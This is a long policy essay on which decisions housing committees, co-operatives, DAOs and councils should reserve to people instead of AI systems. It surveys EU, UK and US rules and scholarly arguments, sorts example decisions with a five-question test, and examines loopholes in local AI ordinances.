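The EU's Digital Services Act sets a narrower rule for online communities. Online platforms must give users at least six months to challenge decisions, such as the removal of a post or the suspension of an account, through a free complaints system. Under Article 20(6), platforms must decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means.

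A requirement for human supervision is weaker than a requirement for a human decision. A platform could let software draft the answer to every complaint while staff oversee the process, and it isn't clear how closely they would have to look at each one. The duty falls on the platform's provider, not on a volunteer moderator who bans somebody from a forum, and the article doesn't settle whether such a ban counts as the platform's own decision. Providers with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million are generally exempt, so a small community that hosts its own forum usually has no such duty.

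Article 20(6) doesn't cover the housing committee's refusals, because turning down an application for a flat isn't moderation of an online platform. If the committee moderated a residents' forum on a large platform, the rule could help a resident whose post the platform had deleted.

### State laws in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) says that U.S. AI laws are few and limited in reach, and that proposed laws mostly target particular uses and industries. New York City's best-known law in this area, for example, covers hiring tools. A few states have passed laws on how their own governments use AI.

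Montana's House Bill 178, passed in 2025, is unusually relevant to community bodies because it covers local as well as state government. It requires a human "in an appropriate responsible position" to review certain AI recommendations and decisions. If the housing committee were part of a Montana town's government and its refusals fell within the law, someone in such a position would have to review them. A private housing co-operative, however, isn't part of local government.

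Connecticut's 2023 law on government AI focuses on the period before a system goes into use. It requires an inventory of the AI systems that state agencies use, including whether each one makes decisions independently or helps people make them. Agencies must also assess a system's impact before they introduce it. An assessment might have revealed that a quarter of the housing system's refusals were wrong, but it wouldn't ensure that a person reviewed each file. The law covers state agencies, so it wouldn't apply to a town's housing committee.

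### Budgets, plans and bye-laws

Nearly all these rules apply only to decisions about a particular person. Suppose an AI system drafts the committee's budget for next year and moves money from lift repairs to new boilers. A disabled tenant on the fifth floor could be trapped in her flat for weeks, which may be worse than having an application refused. But no one has evaluated her personal data or made a decision about her, so Article 22 and its UK replacement don't apply. Annex III to the AI Act doesn't list budgeting, town planning or the drafting of bye-laws either. It does list systems intended to influence how people vote in an election or referendum, which might cover a chatbot built to sway a local referendum.

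The gap also weakens the protection that individuals do have. Suppose the AI system drafts a new allocation policy under which a child who stays half the week no longer counts towards the number of bedrooms, and the committee adopts it after a quick look. The next year, a separated father applies for a two-bedroom flat and the system recommends refusing him. A committee member reads his whole file, checks the policy and correctly confirms the refusal. His case has had all the human involvement that the ICO could ask for, but he was refused because of a rule that the AI system drafted and nobody examined closely.

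It isn't always clear whether a decision is about an individual. A repair plan that ranks roofs by age is about buildings. But if a predictive tool also used each tenant's complaints and payment record to rank them, it would be evaluating people, and a tenant whose roof leaked for another winter could argue that the ranking was a decision about her.

The law of delegation fills part of this gap for councils, since councillors often have to vote on budgets and bye-laws themselves. A co-operative or residents' association may have fewer legal limits to rely on. Its members or directors may have to approve the budget, but the law usually lets them decide how much of the drafting to hand to an AI system.

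## Reasons for reserving further decisions to people, and objections

After establishing which decisions the law reserves to people, a community body must still choose which others to reserve. Writers have offered several reasons for reserving a decision, and different reasons apply to different decisions. Suppose, for example, that the housing committee's estate is a co-operative. The committee must decide whether to expel a resident whose neighbours accuse him of threatening them. If expelled, he would lose his home. The committee must also decide which of the estate's worn-out roads to repair first.

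*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) makes the fullest case against a general right to a human decision. Huq examined the usual justifications and concluded that none of them supports a right that broad.

### Answering to the people affected

People who lose out from a decision usually want to know who made it and why, and to argue with that person. In *Slaying the Dragon*, a study of decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025) warn that AI decisions are largely opaque and that nobody can attribute them to an accountable person or body.

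*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) sets out two conditions that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven used to tie control to responsibility. The process behind a decision must respond to reasons for and against it, and somebody must take responsibility for that process. The debate began with autonomous weapons, but the conditions also suit the expulsion of a resident. If the resident explains that he was shouting at a man who had just hit his son, the process must be able to consider that. A chair who tells him only that the system flagged him isn't taking responsibility for the decision.

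Huq doubts that a demand for reasons justifies requiring a human decision-maker, since public authorities often give no reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He adds that a machine's decision does rest on human reasons, which its designers supplied when they chose its goals and training data. That's a good answer for the roads, where residents can see why theirs comes third if the committee publishes its formula, but a poor one for the man facing expulsion, because the designers had never heard of him or his son. Huq was writing before language models could read a statement like the man's and reply to it point by point. Such a reply would meet much of the demand for reasons, but the man couldn't vote the software out of office if it decided wrongly.

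A human signature doesn't guarantee much answerability either. Nevada planned to have AI recommend rulings on contested unemployment benefits, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025). The tool would work from the hearing transcript and the evidence, and a human referee would review and sign its recommendation, cutting the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. At those speeds, the housing committee's 240 refusals would take 20 hours instead of 720. Every applicant would have a named person to complain to, but that person might remember very little about the file.

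Ranking the roads requires less human involvement, because residents can vote committee members out over a bad road no matter who drew up the list. It's enough for the committee to adopt the ranking and defend it in public.

### Choices that data can't settle

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone had perfect information. Suppose the committee can afford to repair only one road this year. Mill Road carries most of the traffic. Clinic Path carries little, but it is the only way wheelchair users can reach the doctor. Software scores each road out of ten on two criteria, and the committee decides how much each criterion counts.

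| | Mill Road | Clinic Path |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic helped | 9 | 3 |
| Lack of another route | 2 | 9 |
| Total if traffic counts for 60% | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Total if traffic counts for 40% | 4.8 | 6.6 |

The ranking reverses when traffic gets about 54 per cent of the weight. A better survey could correct the scores, but it couldn't show whether that is too much weight to give traffic.

Liu and Xu say that people must set the aims of an AI system. For example, people from different cultures disagree about whether a self-driving car should put its passengers or pedestrians first in a crash. Huq comes close to agreeing, but for a technical reason. He thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component because machine learning makes predictions from past data, and he saw no prospect of it settling moral questions. Current models can write a decent argument for either weighting of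 the roads. But the residents have to live with the trade-off, and being able to argue for a choice doesn't give a model the right to make it for them.

This reason supports reserving the choice of weights to people, but it doesn't settle who should do the calculations that use them. It also gives only partial protection to the man facing expulsion. If the rules already make a proven threat grounds for expulsion, much of his case depends on whether he made one, which is a question of fact. Deciding whether provocation excuses him does require a value judgment.

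### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a stranger could one day be a defendant, which reminds her that she might have been in his place. Because citizens are judging one another, the verdict is also an act of self-rule. On this view, a legal system will be ready to use robots as jurors when it also puts them on trial.

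In a later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say the argument would hold even if machines became "demonstrably superior in every utilitarian sense". They add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody can automate mercy, even in principle. Software could easily let off one offender in ten, so their claim about automation is more plausible if mercy means forgiveness from someone who might need it one day.

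This argument applies well to expulsion, because any of the seven committee members could face the same accusation under the same rules next year and lose their home, while software has no home to lose. It does not apply to decisions about the roads, which don't involve judging anyone.

In the case of the housing applications, the committee members already live on the estate, so none of them risks being among the 240 people refused. If a judgment's legitimacy depends on role-reversibility, the committee's judgment is little more legitimate than the software's. The same is true of a council whose members all own their homes.

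A more general objection is that people may value role-reversibility for what it produces, such as restraint, sympathy and equal standing. If an AI judge could produce those in another way, swapping places would matter only when the judges are human. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would have to reply that being judged by an equal is valuable in itself. Many people feel that it is, but it's hard to prove to someone who doesn't.

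### Governing oneself

Taking part in a decision can matter to people even when it doesn't change the result. Some legal scholars connect participation with self-worth, and others with the moral responsibility of equal citizens. Huq is sceptical, pointing out that most criminal defendants speak through a lawyer. He concludes that the American right to counsel chiefly protects the freedom to choose a representative. By that reasoning, members who choose an AI system to act for them lose nothing important. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a lawyer argues the defendant's case but doesn't decide it.

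The democratic version of the reason concerns the whole group, because residents who argue about the roads learn what their neighbours need and can change their minds. But voting to let software make decisions about the roads is also self-government, much like hiring a surveyor, and a community that could never delegate a decision would have less control over its affairs.

A lot depends on whether the residents can take the power back. If they dislike the software's choices, they can vote next year to choose the roads themselves, as long as someone still knows how. Expulsion is different because expelled members lose their vote, so the people with the most reason to end the arrangement would no longer have a say in it.

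It also matters who voted for the handover. *QOC DAO* (Jansen and Verdot, 2025) cites turnout as low as 20 to 30 per cent of token holders on important DAO votes, and analyses in which fewer than ten participants held over half the voting power in many DAOs. In such a DAO, a handover described as the community's decision could have been decided by a handful of investors.

### Harm that can't be undone

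Liu and Xu warn that AI mistakes can have irreversible consequences when people lack effective control, and they match the amount of automation to the risk. They would let AI act alone on routine, low-risk work and propose moderate-risk decisions, such as those in content moderation, under human supervision. For high-risk decisions, such as those involving surgical robots, AI should only support the people who decide.

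An expulsion is hard to undo because another family may have moved in by the time the committee discovers its mistake. The committee can usually correct a bad repair list the next year, but by then a cyclist may have hit an unrepaired pothole and broken her neck. A community that sorted decisions by topic would miss that a routine repair decision can also cause irreversible harm.

Caution supports reserving decisions to people only if people make fewer serious mistakes than software. If software wrongly expelled fewer residents, caution would favour letting the software decide. Whoever decides, caution supports a waiting period and a second review before anyone changes a resident's locks.

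### The case for letting machines decide

People are slow and inconsistent, and some are prejudiced. Huq argues that machine-learning tools will often make fewer mistakes overall than humans doing the same task. He cites a study of courts deciding whether to release people charged with domestic violence. Relying on a model's forecasts could have cut the rate of repeat offending among those released from 20 to 10 per cent. He notes that others dispute whether anyone can predict violence by an individual.

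The argument is strong when applied to the housing applications. Suppose seven volunteers without software would have wrongly refused 90 qualified people. The system wrongly refuses 60, so a right to a human decision would lead to 30 more wrongful refusals. Adding human review might not help either. If the members accepted 30 of the 60 but also accepted 40 of the 180 applicants who don't qualify, the number of errors would rise from 60 to 70.

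Huq considers a hard case for his view. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was refused federal housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into it. He replies that every system makes mistakes, including criminal courts, so one should ask whether the system that classified her was flawed, not whether it erred in her case. Instead of a right to a human decision, he tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would at least require that the system not rely on flawed training data and that it meet the industry's usual standards of performance. This right would do little for Taylor, but later applicants would gain more from a repaired system than from one careful reviewer.

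He also thinks machines could spare people some humiliation. Welfare claimants often face stigma, and some may find it easier to describe their debts to a program than to a neighbour on the housing committee.

Consistency is less clearly a benefit. Software that misreads one kind of payslip will misread every payslip of that kind, which makes the fault easier to find but puts all the harm on the same group. Huq takes unequal errors seriously but points out that it is mathematically impossible to equalise all the common measures of false positives across groups at once, and that returning to human decisions wouldn't solve the problem.

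Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to using human failings as an argument for machines. They say decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which comparing error rates leaves out. That seems right for the expulsion. The objection is less convincing when the only question is whether an applicant's income is under the limit, and it doesn't apply to decisions about potholes.

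Huq himself distinguishes evidence of the odds from evidence that depends on the facts of the case, which helps to separate the two test matters. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, infers from the odds that the screen is blue, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. Both may be right, but only the friend would have believed something different if the screen had been another colour. Evidence like the owner's is good enough for predictions, such as which road will crack next winter, but works badly for blame. If the committee expelled people because they resembled past offenders, good behaviour wouldn't protect anyone, so the threat of expulsion wouldn't deter misconduct.

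He doesn't think this justifies a right to a human decision. Machines can use evidence about individuals, people often rely on generalisations, and in his view the interest in deterrence belongs to the state, not the person accused. But a resident who has never threatened anybody also has an interest in not losing his home because of a statistical probability. That interest gives him a claim to a decision based on evidence about what he did, though software could examine such evidence too.

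Jansen and Verdot propose the most ambitious plan, which would move DAOs to full automation in three steps. First, members would break each decision into a question, options and weighted criteria, then score the options themselves, similar to the road example. Next, AI agents representing different stakeholders would do the scoring, but people would still make the final decision. In the last step, the agents would decide. Jansen and Verdot say the potential advantages include speed, consistency and freedom from human bias and collusion. Their method would also record why a proposal failed, which a yes-or-no vote doesn't.

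They acknowledge that full automation needs a degree of trust in AI that is "not yet achieved". One study they cite found that an AI's recommendations matched about 97 per cent of a community's past decisions. This shows an impressive ability to imitate those decisions, but if ten large investors had made them, the AI would have learned to agree with those investors.

### What people accept

Surveys and experiments suggest that people prefer human judges, at least in court. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat mentions research in which people saw human judges as fairer than AI judges, a difference known as the human-AI fairness gap. Huq quotes a 2018 study in which participants objected to "the very idea" of an algorithm making an important decision from past data. He also cites a 2018 survey in which most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual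 care, but virtual care includes video calls with human doctors, so the survey may not show a preference for humans over AI.

The case of Flint, Michigan, is more relevant to the roads. The city had a machine-learning system that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Huq reports that in 2018 the city gave it up under pressure from the community and went back to having people choose, and they found defective pipes at a far lower rate. By the philosophers' reasons, pipes are about the easiest matter to give to a machine, because nobody is to blame and the question is mostly one of fact. Residents still objected, so a committee that introduces road-ranking software should expect objections too, and should explain the ranking before the digging starts.

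AI might increase participation. In the study with the 97 per cent match, simulations suggested that AI summaries and recommendations could raise voter turnout by around 40 per cent. But the voters were simulated, and the scenario still had people casting the votes.

The public's preference for human decisions may also give way in time to calls for decisions by AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024). Public support carries some weight in arguments about rights. In examining the case for a right to a human decision, Shany (2023) lists broad political support among the things that have justified new human rights in the past, along with moral claims and an analysis of the problem. On the estate, however, the 60 people who get homes will probably be happier with the software than the 60 it wrongly refuses, so a committee that wants to know whether people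 accept its system has to ask both groups.

### A chatbot for mayor and a virtual minister

In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, a town of just under 65,000 people, and promised to let a chatbot govern. *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate* (Thier, 2024) reports that he had built the chatbot, VIC, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and pledged to serve as its "meat avatar". Election officials kept VIC's name off the ballot because only qualified electors can be candidates, and VIC, unlike Miller, wasn't a registered voter (Laramie County, *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller*, 2024).

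OpenAI shut down his account during the campaign. He won 327 of the 11,036 votes, about 3 per cent, and conceded the next day, according to Fox News' *Wyoming mayor's race sees AI candidate curveball*. One eccentric candidate's result is weak evidence of what voters think of AI in general. The case better shows a limit of the county's rule, which kept an AI off the ballot but couldn't prevent a human candidate from promising to follow all its decisions.

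In September 2025 Albania's Prime Minister, Edi Rama, promoted Diella, an AI chatbot on the government's services website, to minister and promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". As DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) notes, the constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. The decree appointing the cabinet didn't list Diella and made Rama responsible for the virtual minister's "establishment and functioning". A month later, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real role in decisions.

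The actor Anila Bisha has since sued the government over the use of her face and voice for Diella and is seeking €1 million, DW reported. The government denies misusing her likeness. Prosecutors have also charged the director and deputy director of the agency that developed Diella over alleged tender-rigging, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Nobody had been indicted by August 2026, and the tenders in question didn't include Diella's development. Still, the case shows that a machine may not be incorruptible, because people choose its data, run it and can change it.

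By August the government still hadn't fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. On 17 November 2026 the public broadcaster still called Diella "minister" in Kalemi (2026), *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, a report on Diella's presentation of a new system for central government purchasing. Rama told the audience that technology would support every step of the process but that people would still make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Fourteen months after the appointment, the government itself was describing an advisory system in Diella's field of work.

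### Which reasons support a ban

A flat ban forbids AI from making a decision even if the AI would decide better and the person affected doesn't mind. A right of appeal is weaker, because it lets AI decide first and brings in a person only on request.

Role-reversible judgment is the only one of these reasons that supports a complete ban on expulsion by AI. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss one another's work, reads Brennan-Marquez and Henderson as saying that some kinds of robotic judging shouldn't happen. If the wrong is being judged by something that can't be judged itself, greater accuracy doesn't remove it, and an appeal comes too late to prevent it. Mercy alone doesn't justify a ban, because a human appeal panel could still forgive a resident whom software had expelled, much as a pardon can follow a conviction.

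The argument from values also supports a ban, but on letting software decide the weights for the roads or the grounds for expulsion. Appeals are little use against these choices. The wheelchair users on Clinic Path, for example, have no individual decision to appeal against, so they need a vote on the weights.

Answerability and caution support a right of appeal, as long as a person hears the case afresh and gives reasons before the resident loses his home. But this right doesn't protect a resident who never appeals, perhaps because he is frightened or didn't understand the letter. When the penalty is this heavy, that is a good practical reason for the committee to make the original decision. For the roads, self-government requires only a real power to take the decision back, not a ban on AI decisions or a right of appeal.

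Huq would put the effort into testing the system, because he thinks reviewing individual cases will rarely be the best use of scarce resources. He is probably right about roads, since the committee can compare the software's forecasts with the roads that failed. But he limits his argument to decisions made in large numbers, with enough past data to support good predictions. A co-operative might expel two people in ten years, too few to show whether its software is well calibrated. So even by Huq's argument, the committee should keep deciding expulsions. The 1,200 housing applications a year are enough to test the system, but one that gets a quarter of its refusals wrong would probably fail.

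## Sorting decisions and writing the limits into a rule

An agenda is a poor guide to the decisions a community body makes, because one item can cover several. "Allocation of homes" involves writing the policy, reading payslips, deciding who is eligible, ranking the eligible applicants and making the offers. A rule that "the committee allocates homes" doesn't specify which of those tasks the AI system may do. The housing committee could make a better list of its decisions from a year of minutes and outgoing letters. The minutes record what members voted on, and the letters show what staff or software settled without a vote, such as closing an application because a document was missing.

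Some city proposals sort AI systems instead of decisions. *The Berkeley Rule* (Bartlett and Tregub, 2026), a framework for Berkeley, California, suggests three tiers of risk: low for meeting summarisers, medium for tools that do the initial sorting of permit applications, and high for systems used to decide eligibility for housing. A draft ordinance in North Adams, Massachusetts, has only two tiers. Council President Ashley Shade, who proposed it, counts even an AI library catalogue as high-risk because the library is a public service (iBerkshires, *North Adams Looks to Regulate AI Use in Public Systems*).

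Tiers help a city choose which systems to inspect first. They work less well as limits, because one system can do several jobs. The housing committee's software would be low-risk when summarising comments and high-risk when checking eligibility. In North Adams, the library catalogue would be in the same tier as police software.

### Five questions to ask of each decision

Once the body has set aside the decisions that statute already reserves, it can ask five questions about each of the others:

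1. Does it involve discretion? If two careful people could read the same file and properly reach different results, it does.
2. Does it choose between values, such as helping the most drivers or helping people who have no other route?
3. Can the body reverse it before it does serious harm?
4. Does it bear on somebody's rights or standing, such as their home, their membership or their vote?
5. Does it recur often enough for the body to measure errors?

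A run of correct decisions gives a rough upper limit on software's error rate. If the software gets *n* decisions right in a row, its true error rate *p* could still be as high as the value at which such a run has a one-in-twenty chance of happening, given by (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. That limit is 1 per cent after 300 correct decisions and 78 per cent after two correct expulsions, which might take a co-operative ten years. The calculation assumes that somebody can tell which decisions were right, and nobody can do that for a choice between values.

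The answers put each decision into one of three groups. The body should *reserve* to people any decision that chooses between values, or that affects somebody's rights or standing and is hard to reverse. An authorised *person with AI advice* should make any other decision that involves discretion or affects rights or standing, and can start from the system's recommendation. The remaining decisions can be *automated with review*, meaning that the output takes effect and people check it afterwards, if the body can reverse the results and measure the errors. If it can't do both, a person should decide.

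Here is how ten decisions on the estate come out, if it is a co-operative:

| Decision | Discretion | Values | Reversible | Rights or standing | Errors measurable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the weights for rankings | Yes | Yes | Next year | Indirectly | No | Reserved |
| Adopting the budget | Yes | Yes | Partly | Indirectly | No | Reserved |
| Expelling a resident | Yes | Partly | Hardly | Yes | No | Reserved |
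| Offering a home | Some | No | Not once let | Yes | Yes | Reserved |
| Refusing an application | Some | No | Until the homes go | Yes | Yes | Person with AI advice |
| Banning a resident from the forum | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Person with AI advice |
| Ordering road repairs by agreed weights | Some | No | Mostly | No | Yes | Person with AI advice |
| Accepting an application as eligible | No | No | Until an offer | No | Yes | Automated with review |
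| Shutting off gas after a leak alarm | No | No | Yes | No | Only in drills | Automated with review |
| Booking the common room | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Automated with review |

### The hard cases

The whole committee should vote on offers of homes rather than automate them. An offer is good news for the family that gets it, but once they have signed a tenancy, everyone lower on the list has lost that home.

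One member can refuse an application if the committee has time to put a wrongly refused applicant back on the list before it lets the homes. If it sends refusals on Monday and lets the homes on Friday, there's no time to correct a mistake, so the whole committee should decide refusals too. A month's gap would allow time for corrections and keep the work manageable, because one member could still decide refusals alone.

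To keep discretion out of acceptance, the software must accept only files that meet every fixed limit in the policy. A file that raises a doubtful point should go to a member.

The road list is in the middle group only because the committee has already voted on the weights. Without that vote, the list should be reserved to people. A body can often split a decision this way, keeping the choice of values and handing most of the calculation to the AI.

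A ban is a minor penalty on many forums. But if the co-operative announces its meetings only on the forum, a banned resident may miss a vote, and the ban then resembles a partial expulsion.

The procedure doesn't work for the gas alarm. Alarms are too rare for the committee to measure errors in normal use, so if it applied the five questions, it would leave the decision to a person, and a volunteer asleep at 3 a.m. might not answer the phone. The committee needs an exception for protective steps that can't safely wait and that it can undo. Software could close the valve, and a qualified person would decide when to reopen it. The exception should cover only equipment. Otherwise somebody will eventually use it to justify automatically locking out a resident whose neighbours have accused him of threats.

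People will disagree about some of the answers, especially those marked "partly" or "some". Sorting decisions into groups is partly a choice between values, so the members should vote on the finished table and review it each year. An advisory system can draft the table, but it shouldn't decide what it is allowed to do.

### Automatic approvals and human refusals

The table treats acceptances and refusals differently, although both come from the same eligibility check. Favourable outcomes can be automatic, but unfavourable ones need a person. *The Berkeley Rule* (Bartlett and Tregub, 2025), an early draft of Berkeley's framework, contained something similar. It suggested that software could automatically approve low-risk permits, such as those for solar panels or fence repairs, and it barred automated systems from taking punitive measures without human oversight. It was less clear about refusing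 a permit, which isn't obviously a punitive measure. The 2026 version mentions only accelerating low-risk approvals.

The rule cuts the members' reading by 80%. If a member needs 30 minutes for each file, reading all 1,200 housing applications takes 600 hours, or about 86 hours for each of the seven members. Reading only the 240 recommended refusals takes 120 hours, or about 17 hours per member. All 60 wrongful refusals are in those files, so members who caught every one would correct one mistake for every two hours of reading.

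The rule does nothing about wrongful approvals, which the people who benefit are unlikely to report. Suppose 48 of the 960 acceptances, or 5 per cent, are wrong. Once the members restore the 60 people wrongly refused, the list has 1,020 people. If the 48 had the same chance as everyone else, about three of them would get one of the 60 homes (48 × 60 ÷ 1,020 ≈ 2.8). The true number could well be higher, because software that reads an income as too low may both accept the applicant and rank them as needier than they are.

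Checking all 960 acceptances would take another 480 hours and cancel the saving. But a wrongful approval deprives someone of a home only if it leads to an offer. The committee could therefore read only the top 60 files on the list before it votes, which would take 30 hours, and move down the list if any fail. The total would be 150 hours, a quarter of the original 600.

An approval can also hurt someone who didn't apply, such as a neighbour whose kitchen may lose light if software approves a fence. She has no application for a person to review. Automatic approval is safest when nobody else has a stake. Where neighbours might object, the body could notify them first and send any case with an objection to a person.

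Applicants can lose out without being formally refused. The software might mark an application as incomplete, ask for a missing payslip and close the file after 30 days. It might accept a family for a smaller home than they need. A chatbot might tell someone there's no point in applying. A rule that covers only "refusals" would miss these cases, so it should cover anything that ends an application, reduces what the applicant asked for or discourages them from asking.

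The rule also gives tired volunteers a reason to make the software more lenient. If they set it to recommend 120 refusals instead of 240, their reading time would fall to 60 hours. Some of the extra acceptances would correct wrong refusals, but others would be new mistakes. The committee should vote on any change to the settings and compare results before and after.

Article 22 of the GDPR has no express exception for favourable decisions, so a committee in the EU still has to check whether its automatic acceptances have a legal or similarly significant effect.

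### A queue that rejects nobody

Another possible limit, for distributing scarce aid, lets software put people in a queue but not reject anyone. This is appealing because everyone stays under consideration and the software only suggests whom to help first.

Whether this protects anyone depends on how fast the queue moves. If a body helps *s* people a year, the person in place *r* waits about *r*/*s* years. Suppose the estate has 30 minor repairs waiting and its plumber does ten a day. The last tenant waits three days, so a mistake in the order is a nuisance at worst. The housing list has 1,020 qualified applicants for 60 homes a year, so the last person would wait 17 years even if no later applicant ever went ahead of them. Anyone below place 60 gets no home this year, so for a family that has to leave its flat in March, a low rank is in effect a refusal.

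The queue rule can leave people worse off than the asymmetric rule would. If the software can't reject anyone, all 1,200 applicants stay in the queue, and the 240 it marks as ineligible go to the bottom. Because there are no refusals, no member opens those files, and the 60 mistakes go uncorrected. The applicants might not even get a letter they could contest.

Treating low ranks as refusals solves that problem, but the asymmetric rule then requires much more human review. Only 60 of the 1,200 applicants get a home, so a person would have to read the other 1,140 files. That would take 570 hours, and the rule would save 30 hours instead of 480.

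Letting applicants check the facts would take less of the committee's time. Before the committee votes on the offers, the system could send each applicant the income, household size and medical needs it used to rank them, and give them two weeks to correct mistakes. Members would look into the disputed cases. If a tenth of the 1,020 applicants disputed something, reviewing their cases would take 51 hours. The total would then be about 200 hours, or 29 for each member, which is still a third of the work of reading everything.

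This would catch many misread payslips, but not all, because some people won't open the letter or understand it. It also doesn't remove the legal risk in Europe, where a rank that no person has considered may count as a solely automated decision. A committee that can't accept that risk needs either more readers or a simpler way of choosing, such as a few broad bands of need and a public lottery within the last band that gets any homes.

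### Which local rules are binding

Several American cities have begun writing limits of this kind, but many of the texts are weaker than their headlines suggest. Berkeley's council, for example, adopted its framework on 10 March 2026 in a batch of items passed in one motion (Berkeley City Council, *Annotated Agenda*, 2026). The resolution endorses ten principles but only "encourages" staff to consider them. On the same night the council asked the City Manager to write guidelines for employees, as O'Keefe (2026) proposed in *Citywide Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, with human oversight as one of the principles.

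The wording had softened since the previous summer. In the August 2025 draft, Bartlett and Tregub wrote that AI systems with enforcement powers "must preserve human judgment at the point of action". In the version that went to the vote, "must" became "should". The August draft also gave people a right of appeal against punitive or enforcement actions assisted by high-risk AI. The city would pause the automated action, and a trained employee would make an independent decision within two business days. The later version promises "rapid appeal" without a deadline. It also suggests that the ombudsman who handles residents' complaints about AI could be "an AI bot".

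A resident who followed the news could easily have missed these changes. According to Local News Matters, a Californian news site, city officials said the policy required human review of high-impact systems. The framework still contains a firm sentence against automated punishment without meaningful human oversight. But the resolution only offers the framework "for consideration", so it would be hard to hold an employee to that sentence.

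Other texts are still proposals. The *Model Municipal Ordinance*, a template in the meeting papers of the town of Cottage City, takes effect only if a governing body adopts it. In Somerville, near Boston, councillors introduced a draft ordinance that would ban AI-written police reports and automated housing decisions, as Cortez (2026) reports in *Somerville AI Oversight Ordinance Targets City Hall Use*. North Adams's draft was still before a committee when iBerkshires reported on it.

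Portland's council president has instead proposed a one-year pause on new AI contracts and restrictions on expanding existing systems, according to Focal News' *Portland City Council to Weigh Year-Long Moratorium on New AI Tools* (2026). A pause gives a city time to sort its decisions, but the city still has to sort them. Under such a pause, the housing committee's existing software could go on recommending 240 refusals a year.

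Staff guidelines are quicker to write and easier to change. The information technology department of the City of Cambridge (2025), in Massachusetts, calls its guidelines on generative AI "a living document" and plans to update them regularly. Regular updates make sense for advice on which tools are safe to use. But guidelines are a weak way to protect a promise to residents, because a department that can change them without a council vote can also remove the promise.

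People in North Adams have disagreed about where to draw this line. Shade wants the ordinance to set up a framework and leave detailed policies to the administration, because AI changes quickly and ordinances are slow to amend. Virginia Riehl, who attended the meeting, wanted the ordinance to describe the expertise the city's AI compliance officer should have. Committee members replied that hiring was the mayor's job and that the post would probably go to someone already on staff, such as the IT director. Shade added that residents who disliked the administration's work could vote it out.

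The rule itself should specify who decides, what the software may not do and what record the decider must keep. The administration can handle passwords, training and the layout of forms. An ordinance that names approved software will soon be out of date, but who can refuse somebody a home doesn't depend on how fast technology changes, and waiting for the next election won't help an applicant who needs a flat this month.

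### Loopholes in the wording

These texts rely heavily on the word "meaningful". Under section 4 of the *Model Municipal Ordinance*, AI may not independently make final determinations on benefits, permits or enforcement "without meaningful human review". The ordinance defines "human review" as a qualified municipal employee evaluating and verifying the output, but it doesn't define "meaningful". An officer who approved a day's worth of debt orders because all the lights on a report were green, as at Revenue NSW, could claim to have done both. Section 6 is more useful because it requires employees to exercise independent judgment and keep the authority to override the system, though it doesn't require them to open the file.

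The definition causes another problem for volunteers because it covers only review by an *employee*, while the ordinance applies to boards and commissions as well as departments. If the housing committee were a municipal board, its seven members could read every file and it still wouldn't count as "human review", because they are residents, not employees. Read strictly, the definition also requires an employee to verify every output before anyone uses it even to inform a decision. That would bring back the full 600 hours and rule out automatic acceptances.

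A rule that requires "oversight" is weaker than one that requires "review", because a human on the loop might count as overseeing the system. Bartlett and Tregub require meaningful human oversight before an automated system issues a citation or restricts somebody's access. Boston's 2023 interim guidelines have the same weakness. As Bartlett and Tregub summarise them, staff should not use generative AI to make final decisions "without human supervision", which implies that they may do so with supervision.

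Bans on *fully* automated decisions are easy to avoid too. Bartlett and Tregub describe a New York State policy that doesn't allow entirely automated decisions that significantly affect the public. Unless the policy's requirement for human participation is strictly enforced, an agency could comply by having somebody click "approve". Somerville's proposed ban on automated housing decisions will have the same weakness if "automated" covers only decisions with no human step. A committee could then copy the software's ranking into its minutes, vote on it without discussion and stay within the law.

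Some rules may not cover the software that matters most. Cambridge's guidelines concern generative AI, so they may not apply to predictive software, such as a program that forecasts which tenants will fall behind on rent. The firm sentence in Berkeley's framework covers "punitive or coercive" measures. Refusing a family a home isn't a punishment, and it's debatable whether it counts as "restricting access".

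Exceptions can undo a ban. The prohibitions in section 4 of the *Model Municipal Ordinance* apply "unless expressly authorized by the governing body through a public approval process". A council could therefore adopt the ordinance in January and authorise automated benefit refusals in June. The public process would give residents a chance to object, but the ordinance doesn't require a notice period, a larger majority or evidence that the system works.

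The exception also comes before the whole list, so as written, a council could authorise AI systems known to discriminate and systems that deal with residents without disclosing that they are automated. This is probably a drafting mistake, since other laws would still forbid unlawful discrimination. Section 6 contains no exception and forbids treating any AI output as final without human evaluation. A council that authorised a fully automated system would therefore seem to break its own ordinance, and its lawyers would have to argue that the specific permission overrides the general rule.

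Berkeley's framework has a similar exception for facial recognition, and it too became vaguer. In the 2025 draft, the council could approve the technology only after a public hearing. By 2026 the condition was "a robust public process", which is harder to verify than a hearing because people can disagree about what counts as robust.

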